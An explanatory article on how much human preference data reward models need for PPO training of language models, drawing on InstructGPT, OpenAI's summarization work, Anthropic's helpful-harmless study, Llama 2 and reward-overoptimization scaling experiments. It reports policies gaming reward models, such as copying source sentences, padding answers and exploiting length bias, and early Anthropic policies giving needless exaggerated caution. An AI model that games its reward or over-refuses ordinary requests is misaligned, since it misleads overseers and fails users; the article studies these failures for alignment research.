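# How Much Preference Data a Reward Model Needs for PPO Training of Language Models

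## What a reward model learns and how PPO uses it

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it is given. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moved on to internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main methods for turning such a model into an assistant. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

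Developers rely on judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book. But the judgements are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000. So it matters how many judgements a reward model needs, how good they have to be, and what goes wrong when the reward model is poor.

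### One prompt through three stages

The best-known example of the standard pipeline is OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. One prompt they give as typical is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a contractor writes a good answer to a prompt like this one, and the language model trains to imitate it word by word. OpenAI did this with about 13,000 prompts. Afterwards the model answers requests, whereas the pretrained model might have continued with a list of more requests.

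In the reward modelling stage, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to the career prompt. Suppose it produces four. A gives five workable ideas, B gives five vague ones, C stops after three, and D offers sympathy but no ideas. A labeler ranks them from best to worst as A, B, C, D. This ranking gives six comparisons, each made up of the prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number for a prompt and answer instead of probabilities for the next word. It trains until A tends to score above B, B above C, and so on.

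The last stage uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises expected reward in steps of limited size. The model being trained is now called the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes a new answer to the career prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the words of better-than-expected answers more probable. OpenAI ran 256,000 such episodes on about 31,000 prompts, and every score came from a reward model trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts. No person reads the answers during this stage, so human judgement affects it only through what the reward model has generalised from those rankings.

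### The probability and the loss

The usual reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

and the training loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the label that the person in fact chose. Only the gap between the two scores enters:

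| Score gap (preferred minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |

Widening a gap from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.18, while correcting a pair the model ranks the wrong way round lowers it far more. The same arithmetic makes label errors harmful. Each comparison pushes on the gap with a force of 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives to the labeled preference. If the model scores A above B by 2 and a labeler mistakenly marks B as better, that label pushes about seven times as hard as a correct one would have.

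The size of a gap also reflects how much labelers agree, so honest disagreement produces a small gap. If 73 labelers in 100 prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 1, and the loss settles near 0.58 instead of zero. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) spells out the assumption behind this interpretation, which is that people have an underlying reward function that governs their choices exactly as the formula describes.

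Reward model scores have no natural zero, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. OpenAI shifted its reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of 0. Without a convention like this, scores from different kinds of prompt cannot be compared. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used one open reward model to score three public datasets. The preferred answers in one dataset averaged −4.2, while the rejected answers in another averaged 12.1. The first dataset had short replies, with about 79 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a preferred answer, and the second had much longer ones. A preference label also does not mean that the preferred answer is right, because both answers may be wrong and the reward model still trains on which was less wrong.

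Labelers often grade how strongly they prefer one response, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Most projects keep only which response was preferred. Meta used the strength of preference to set a margin in the reward model's loss for Llama 2, then dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

### What PPO maximizes

Let π be the policy and π₀ the fine-tuned model it started from, now frozen. PPO tries to maximize the average, over prompts x and answers y that the policy itself writes, of

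r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The first term is the reward model's score, and the second penalizes answers that have become more probable since the start of training. The logarithm in the second term, averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the score.

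Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty weak. One extra point of reward, enough to raise a predicted preference from 50% to 73%, offsets the penalty for 50 nats of divergence. The policy that exactly maximizes the objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If one answer scored a point higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities would therefore grow by a factor of e^50, a number with 22 digits. OpenAI stopped training after a fixed number of episodes, and the stopping point, like the penalty, limits how far a policy moves from the original model.

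PPO needs some restraint because the reward model's scores are most reliable on answers that resemble those in its training comparisons. Chaudhari and colleagues use the term misgeneralization for what happens when a flexible model fitted to limited feedback assigns wrong rewards to inputs unlike any it trained on. PPO searches for high scores, so it finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. Past some point, the score keeps rising while people like the answers less. This is called overoptimization, and OpenAI added the KL penalty to mitigate it.

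PPO also limits the size of each update, separately from the penalty. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction (20% in InstructGPT) from its value when the policy wrote the answer. This keeps each update small, but the policy can still move far from π₀ over many updates.

PPO also uses a fourth network, the value function, which estimates the reward still to come at each token so that PPO can judge whether an answer did better than expected. PPO needs a lot of compute because the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value function all have to run together. InstructGPT's final version added a next-word prediction term on pretraining text to the objective, because PPO alone had made the model worse at some public reading-comprehension and translation tests. The added term barely changed labelers' preferences.

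### Where supervised fine-tuning enters

Both the reward model and PPO depend on SFT. SFT supplies the answers that people compare. Most of OpenAI's comparisons came from supervised models, and some came from policies already trained with PPO. SFT also often supplies the reward model's starting weights, and it produces the policy that PPO starts from, which is also the π₀ in the penalty.

InstructGPT's final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets, a choice made "mostly for historical reasons". Ouyang and colleagues report similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model. This is some evidence against the starting weights being decisive, at least at this scale, but they give no figures for the comparison.

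The source of the answers being compared may matter more. Lambert describes a working assumption in the field that the best comparisons are on-policy, meaning the answers are sampled from the current model or a close relative, because different models write differently. He concedes, though, that the need for such data is poorly documented. Measuring how much SFT itself improves a reward model requires experiments.

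### Prompts, rankings and comparisons

A reported dataset size of "33,000 examples" could refer to prompts or comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model trained on 33,207 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, which is six for four answers and 36 for nine. The dataset therefore contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped.

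Those 36 comparisons are not independent. A labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. A ranking of nine responses picks out one of 362,880 possible orders, which is about 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent labels could carry 36 bits. The comparisons also share one prompt and one person's reading of it, so a misreading spoils all of them.

Because of this dependence, the reward model overfitted within a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all comparisons into one pool. Each answer could appear in as many as eight comparisons. They fixed this by processing all comparisons from a prompt together and averaging their losses, so that each prompt counts once however many answers it has. They still trained for only one pass, because further passes quickly made predictions on unseen data worse.

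Preference counts are also hard to compare because developers can turn one long conversation into many training prompts, and because cleaning removes examples. Chang and colleagues started with 112,052 examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset, and kept 75,815 after removing missing, empty and degenerate responses. Two projects that both report "100,000 preferences" may therefore differ severalfold in how much human judgement their data contains.

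### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a reward model reliable may have any of three measurements in mind.

Held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, is the easiest measure to compute. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on comparisons from labelers who had contributed training data and 69.6% on comparisons from other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but the ceiling on accuracy is probably higher. If every labeler sided with the majority equally often, 72.6% agreement between pairs would mean that each did so about 84% of the time, so a model that always predicted the majority view would also score about 84%.

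Asking people to judge a policy at every step of PPO costs too much, so researchers use a large fixed reward model, called the gold model, instead. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a second reward model, and PPO optimizes the second model's score, called the proxy reward. The gold model then scores the resulting policy, and this score is the gold reward. This method makes hundreds of runs possible, but it assumes that the gold model errs in roughly the way people do, or that its errors don't matter.

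The third measurement is whether people prefer the trained policy's answers, which is what developers wanted from training. The result depends on which model the policy is compared with. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but that figure includes the gains from SFT. They preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time, which is the fairer measure of what the comparisons and PPO added.

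The three can diverge. OpenAI found that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons than the 6-billion-parameter one, yet the smaller model produced equally strong policies in preliminary experiments. The criteria for judging responses can also change between training and testing. OpenAI's labelers prioritized helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A reward model that predicted the training labels perfectly could therefore still have steered the policy somewhat away from the behavior preferred in the final evaluations.

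### Reward models and PPO in 2025 and 2026

Developers now rely less on learned reward models. For mathematics, code and precise instructions, they can often check an answer automatically by comparing it with a known result or running tests, and these checks are harder to exploit than a learned score. Lambert describes DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, as trained mostly with such rewards, with preference reward models added in a final mixed stage. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models, then distil them into a single student model.

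Use of PPO has declined more than use of reward models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now popular for reasoning, samples several answers to a prompt and scores each relative to the group, so it needs no value function. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, doesn't need one either. Direct preference optimization needs neither a value function nor a reward model, and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Human labels have also become less common. According to Lambert, many new teams use AI judgements or download a finished reward model instead of collecting their own comparisons.

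Amazon's Rufus-Air, from September 2026, has most of these features. Only the last of its eight training stages uses a learned reward model, an open one called Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the algorithm is GRPO. Chang and colleagues put that stage last to give the policy less time to exploit an easily gamed score. The stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, although the judge was another language model, not a person. When the team instead used prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They concluded that the reward model could not score those prompts reliably. Switching from PPO to GRPO does not remove that problem, because both algorithms train the policy to increase the reward model's score even when that score is unreliable.

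## Human comparisons at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, 2019 to 2023

Five projects published between 2019 and 2023, three at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic and Meta, set the customary sizes for preference datasets. The teams mainly wanted to show that training on human preferences works, and finding the smallest sufficient dataset was at most a secondary goal. Some teams compared different amounts of human data, and later experiments extend these comparisons using a simulated judge instead of people. Although the five projects' models are now old, their labels came from real people, and their papers describe both the labels and the results of PPO training.

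### 5,000 labels for style, 60,000 for summaries

The earliest project began with a modest task. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used PPO to make GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, continue passages from books in a happier or more vividly descriptive style. The policy read 32 to 64 tokens and wrote about 24 more. A labeler saw four continuations and picked the best, because reading the passage takes time and a labeler who has read it may as well judge several continuations. The reward model's loss extends the two-answer formula to four:

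−log( e^r(best) / sum of e^r over all four )

A model that gives all four the same score has a loss of 1.39.

About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a policy that labelers preferred to the original model on 88% of passages for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 choices made almost no difference, since labelers preferred the resulting policy to the one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time for happiness and 53% for descriptiveness.

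Another experiment in the same paper required many more labels. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, so that they knew the true reward exactly. A smaller policy, with 124 million parameters, needed 20,000 to 60,000 labels to do nearly as well as PPO with direct access to the classifier. The two results don't conflict, because nearly matching a perfect reward model takes more labels than beating the starting model.

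Summarization went worse, even with twelve times as much data. The team trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels for each. The policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, skipping greetings and other preamble. Labelers preferred these copies to human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences, which beat the trained policy 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

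Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The original model copied occasionally and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced the copying. This doesn't explain why labelers rejected good human summaries, though. The second is that some labelers checked for copying because it was a faster way to judge accuracy. The team was collecting labels continuously during PPO, which made quality control harder, and it failed to catch the problem.

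Random disagreement among labelers seems to have mattered less than this shared shortcut. On the happiness task, two labelers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, against 25% by chance, yet 5,000 labels still produced a good policy. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed 46% of the time, but the result was worse. Independent errors tend to cancel as labels accumulate, but when many labelers share a shortcut, the reward model learns it more precisely with more labels.

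The summarization runs also show how unreliable a single comparison of dataset sizes can be:

| Policy with 60,000 labels against | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| policy with 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| policy with 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |

Each figure comes from 1,024 articles, each judged by three labelers, so the judging was fairly thorough. The reversals probably come from differences between training runs, which the team didn't have the resources to repeat.

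### The same number of labels, better summaries

A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts with 64,832 comparisons and got much better results. Labelers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The team checked that copying did not account for the gains and found that length explained only part of them. Correcting for length lowered preference for the policies over the human-written summaries by about 5 points.

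More data can't explain the improvement. If anything, the second dataset contained less information about human preferences than the first, because each label was a choice between two summaries (at most one bit) instead of four (at most two bits).

OpenAI had also changed how it worked with labelers. It trained them with detailed instructions and feedback, answered their questions in a chat room, and dismissed the weakest. Before reading the post, labelers wrote down what each of the two summaries seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On one subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). In 2019, an author and a labeler had picked the same summary out of four less than half the time.

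OpenAI made these changes because the 2019 labelers had rewarded the wrong thing, so better labeling is a plausible cause of the better summaries. But the models were also larger, at up to 6.7 billion parameters, and PPO now started from a model already trained on human-written summaries. The new starting point is a serious rival explanation, because when Ziegler and colleagues tried it in 2019, copying fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news. The 2019 labelers still preferred the policy that copied 80% of the time on Reddit. They had some reason to, because the less extractive policy often garbled facts. Ziegler and colleagues judged only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries accurate, against 26 of 30 for the policy that copied more.

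Once OpenAI had careful labelers, discarding their weaker labels didn't help. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence comparisons were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but leaving them out made the model worse. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with the others didn't improve it either. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison so that the same labeling time covered more comparisons.

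### Larger datasets against larger reward models

In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues also trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

These gains are small for a dataset that took thousands of hours to label. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, or three doublings, would add about 3.3 points. Tripling the data would add roughly as much as doubling the model size. If the trend held beyond the range OpenAI tested, ten times the data would add less than 4 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the full dataset was already approaching the accuracy of a single human labeler, so there may not have been much left to gain on this measure.

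OpenAI measured the accuracy of the reward models in this sweep but didn't run PPO against each one, so the results don't show whether 3 points of accuracy make a visibly better policy. A reward model with high overall accuracy can also have a consistent bias. When labelers edited summaries to improve them, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, nearly matching a separate group of people at 84.1%. When the edits made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. PPO can exploit a bias towards length on every prompt.

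Anthropic found a similar pattern in open-ended conversation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models, which they call preference models, at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons and with the logarithm of model size. Doubling either therefore adds about the same amount of accuracy each time, so each new comparison adds less than the one before it. The trend was less regular when helpfulness and harmlessness data were mixed, and OpenAI's summary comparisons didn't follow a simple line.

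Anthropic trained its reward models on other ranking data before training them on human comparisons. This stage, called preference model pretraining, followed ordinary pretraining and isn't reflected in Anthropic's comparison counts. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, aiming to get more from each human comparison. Another team that collected the same number of comparisons but skipped this stage might therefore end up with a weaker reward model.

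Ouyang and colleagues kept InstructGPT's reward model at 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, because this saved a lot of compute and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. The instability was also a concern for PPO's value function, which OpenAI initialized with the reward model's weights.

### How far PPO could push each reward model

Stiennon and colleagues tested when reward models stop being useful by training policies against a single reward model with different KL penalties and having labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with those preferences. OpenAI's final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats from their supervised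 starting points, compared with 250 for one heavily overoptimized policy.

The reward model in that experiment was an earlier one with 1.3 billion parameters. The label counts in the paper's appendix add up to about 47,000 comparisons for it. Only about 2,600 of these (6%) included a summary from a PPO-trained policy, and all 2,600 came from one policy that had moved just 1.8 nats. The reward model was therefore scoring text far from anything in its training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of too few labels from the effect of labeling summaries unlike the ones being scored. In the final dataset, PPO-trained policies wrote at least one of the two summaries in more than a fifth of the comparisons.

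Human tests like this one are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues devised a cheaper check that works in four steps:

1. Split the comparisons into two halves.
2. Train a separate reward model on each half.
3. Run PPO against one of them, the training reward model.
4. Score the policy with the other, the test reward model, throughout.

The training and test reward models' scores should rise together if the policy is improving, but only the training score should keep rising if the policy is exploiting quirks that the training reward model learned from its half of the data. With 52-billion-parameter reward models, the two scores agreed until PPO had processed about 150,000 samples. After that, the training reward model gave higher scores than the test one.

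Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Both halves of the data come from the same labelers and the same kinds of prompt, so the two reward models may share mistakes that the check would miss, as the paper acknowledges. If all the labelers had favored copying, for instance, both scores would have risen without the summaries improving. Splitting the data also halves what each reward model can train on, leaving about 70,000 of the roughly 140,000 comparisons in Anthropic's main dataset.

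The KL penalty had little effect on Anthropic's policies. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed under 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a reward point. They suggest it might have been unnecessary.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) reports that, for much of training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount d. Nobody has optimized the starting policy for this reward, so reward changes in proportion to d. The divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it has no linear term and grows with d². Reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence, and doubling the gain in reward requires four times the divergence. This relationship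 predicts how much divergence a given score requires, but not whether people will agree with the score.

### Which prompts, and whose answers

Some of the clearest evidence from these projects shows that the content of the examples matters, not just their number. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and labelers wrote the rest. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than the one OpenAI had fine-tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations. The public tasks leaned towards classification and short factual answers, which customers seldom asked for. This result is about supervised fine-tuning,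 but it shows that the number of examples is a poor guide to their value when they don't match how the model will be used.

Anthropic ran into a related problem with its first round of data, which had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* answer, and the conversation continued from there. The reward model learned which answers to avoid, but its data contained few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Early in the project, policies responded to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as urging users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness while helpfulness could still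 improve. They reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in PPO, and recommended that future labelers choose the best answer instead of the worst.

The answers in a comparison can also become outdated as the policy improves. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried to prevent this by collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model 19 times during PPO. This made no difference for style. For summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained this way to one whose 60,000 labels were all on the original model's outputs, by 64% to 36% on Reddit (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% to 35% on news. But the system was complicated, and bad labels could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. The team recommended working in batches, with each round of labeling followed by reward model training and then PPO with the reward model fixed, before collecting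 new labels on the updated policy's outputs.

Roughly once a week for five weeks, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare answers from its latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. The team reasoned that reward models become less reliable at high scores because their training data contains few very good answers, and that the newest policies would supply more. Good answers are also harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model, trained on all the data, was 74% accurate on comparisons between answers from the first model, 70% on answers selected as the best of several (usually 16) by an early reward model, and 67% on answers from the weekly policies.

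Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test to check that the gains didn't come only from having more data. One policy trained against a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons, all from the first round. The other trained against a reward model that had learned from the same total, with about 15,000 each from the first round, the selected answers and the weekly policies. All training settings matched, and both runs covered helpfulness only. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model used the mixed data.

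This is the best evidence in any of the five projects that the source of the answers matters when the number of labels stays fixed. However, there was only one run on each side, and the mixture added both selected answers and weekly policies, so the test can't separate their effects. Anthropic also thinks its crowdworkers probably improved over the project, so the newer labels may have been better as well as more relevant. Google DeepMind returned to the question in 2026, comparing 20,000 labels with 200,000.

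Meta collected comparisons on a larger scale. *Llama 2*, by Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), describes more than a million, gathered in successive batches with answers from the latest version of Meta's chat model. Like Anthropic, Meta did this so that the reward model would be trained on the kind of answers the current policy writes. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build and use alignment data, Meta also trained its reward models on Anthropic's conversations, OpenAI's summary comparisons, and data from Stanford and from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. It had first used public data to start training the reward models while it was still collecting its own labels. The number of Meta's own labels therefore leaves out part of the data Llama 2's reward models learned from, and it doesn't show whether they needed a million.

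### Why the counts don't line up

The projects of 2019 to 2022 differ in nearly every column:

| Project | Human judgements | Reward model parameters | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 choices among four, per task | 774 million | — | 38% on happiness (chance is 25%) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 choices among four, per task | 774 million | — | 46% on Reddit (chance is 25%) |
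| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 pairs | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 62.4% and 66.5%, on news articles after training on Reddit | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | rankings for 33,207 prompts | 6 billion | 72.4% for labelers in the training data, 69.6% for others | 72.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | about 162,000 pairs, including 22,000 from weekly policies | up to 52 billion | 74%, 70% and 67%, depending on the source of the answers | about 63%, researchers with crowdworkers |

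The differences in the accuracy column reflect more than data size. The accuracy of Anthropic's reward model varies by 7 points depending on which answers it judges, about twice the gain from using eight times as much data in OpenAI's summary experiment. The test sets also differ in how they handle close calls. Anthropic left out comparisons where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which removes some of the hardest cases and should raise measured accuracy. A lower score may also reflect a harder task or noisier labels.

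OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on written demonstrations before PPO, whereas Anthropic used none. Anthropic started from a model trained to act as though its prompt already contained examples of good conversations, which Bai and colleagues describe as much closer to prompting than to supervised training. People preferred both companies' final policies to the starting models, so a large model doesn't strictly need written demonstrations. Neither company tested whether demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons a reward model needs by training with and without them on the same preference data.

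## Two scaling experiments with a simulated judge

No two of the human-labeled projects differ only in how much data they used, so comparing them can't show how much preference data a reward model needs. A controlled test would need people to label datasets of many sizes and judge the policies from many PPO runs, which would cost too much.

Two studies used a gold model instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) measured how far a policy can optimize a reward model before the policy's answers get worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, MIT, 2026) examined how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons.

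### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. A supervised fine-tuned policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the answer that the gold model scored higher was labeled as preferred. The smaller reward models, called proxies, were trained only on these labels, not on the gold scores.

Once the gold model exists, producing more labels takes only computing time. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons, kept 10,000 for testing, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also tried best-of-N, which samples N answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimization against the proxy.

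The paper illustrates this with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, the proxy's top choice was the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 100 samples, the top choice was a sentence about a tornado stirring up winds full of sharp debris. The proxy scored it at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. Out of 30,000 samples, the top choice was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge.

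Most people would probably still pick the sponge, so the gold model has faults of its own. The experiment still works, because it only needs a fixed target that the proxy learns imperfectly, but these faults limit what we can conclude about people. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. If OpenAI's 2019 labelers had been the gold standard, policies that copied sentences would have counted as a success. The gold labels also contain no random errors. And because the gold and proxy models both descend from GPT-3, their mistakes may be more alike than a person's and a reward model's would be.

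### Almost no learning below 2,000 comparisons

Proxies of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693. After 2,000 comparisons the loss was 0.686, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of 50.4%. After 8,000 the loss was 0.655, which corresponds to a probability of 51.9%. The gold scores of best-of-N answers also stayed low until about 2,000 comparisons.

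To check whether the small datasets had simply given the proxies too few training steps, Gao and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 comparisons for four epochs, which takes as many steps as one epoch on 8,000. The loss barely changed, to 0.684, and the gold score didn't improve, whereas one epoch on 8,000 different comparisons did substantially better. Extra epochs therefore didn't make up for having less data at this scale, although later work has trained reward models for several epochs on larger datasets.

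The experiment doesn't establish 2,000 comparisons as a general minimum. The larger proxies didn't cross the threshold much earlier than the small ones. This result contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be an artifact of their setup. The experiment does suggest that a reward model can learn almost nothing from a very small dataset.

Above the threshold, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. For PPO, though, Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data for only one proxy size, 12 million parameters, which is 1/500 the size of the gold model. They found no simple formula relating the amount of data to the result.

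### How gold reward rises and falls

They did find a formula for what happens during PPO. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The gain in gold reward is then roughly

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α sets how fast the gain grows early on and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty's coefficient.) The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β. At the peak the slope is zero, so log d = α/β − 1, and the peak lies at

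d = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height of the peak is βd.

Small changes in β have large effects because β appears inside an exponential. With an illustrative α = 1 and β = 0.30, the gain peaks at 3.1 when d = 10.3, a divergence of about 106 nats. With β = 0.35, it peaks at 2.2, at about 41 nats. Raising β by a sixth therefore cuts the divergence at the peak by more than half and the peak gain by more than a quarter.

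The formula also shows what a badly chosen stopping point costs, and the answer is the same for every α and β:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% |
| one half | 95% |
| the same | 100% |
| twice | 92% |
| four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Stopping at half the ideal divergence loses very little of the gain, while overshooting by a factor of four loses more than a third of it. A developer who can't measure the gold reward should therefore prefer stopping too early to stopping too late.

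Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, while α was nearly the same for all of them. PPO against a small reward model therefore starts out almost as well as PPO against a large one, but the simulated judge's score begins to fall sooner.

Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to their results after trying several others, and it can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The evidence for the best-of-N version, R(d) = d(α − βd), is stronger. They chose it using results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

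Random noise in the proxy's score could explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but under Gao and colleagues' assumptions about the noise, it could not explain why gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy's score were the gold score plus noise unrelated to the answer's quality. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two varied equally, gold reward would rise half as fast as proxy reward.

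They think the fall instead happens mainly because the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy might learn to reward length, and PPO would keep lengthening answers past the point where extra length helps.

### What a KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, it worked like early stopping. The policy stopped diverging from its starting point sooner, but at any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend heavily on PPO's settings.

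Later experiments with open models reproduced the rise and fall. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, flipped 25% of the labels, and saw a similar pattern when they varied the amount of data for PPO. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same pattern with a different family of models.

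Coste and colleagues also printed some of the overoptimized answers. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy named the right one, then added a long paragraph that repeatedly called it "a major hub".

In the runs by Coste and colleagues, a penalty strong enough to prevent the decline (a coefficient of 0.2) also left gold reward considerably lower. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough when they trained five reward models on the same comparisons and used either the lowest of the five scores or an average that was lowered wherever the five disagreed. So a developer can get more from a fixed set of labels by making the reward model harder to exploit, rather than relying on a strong penalty.

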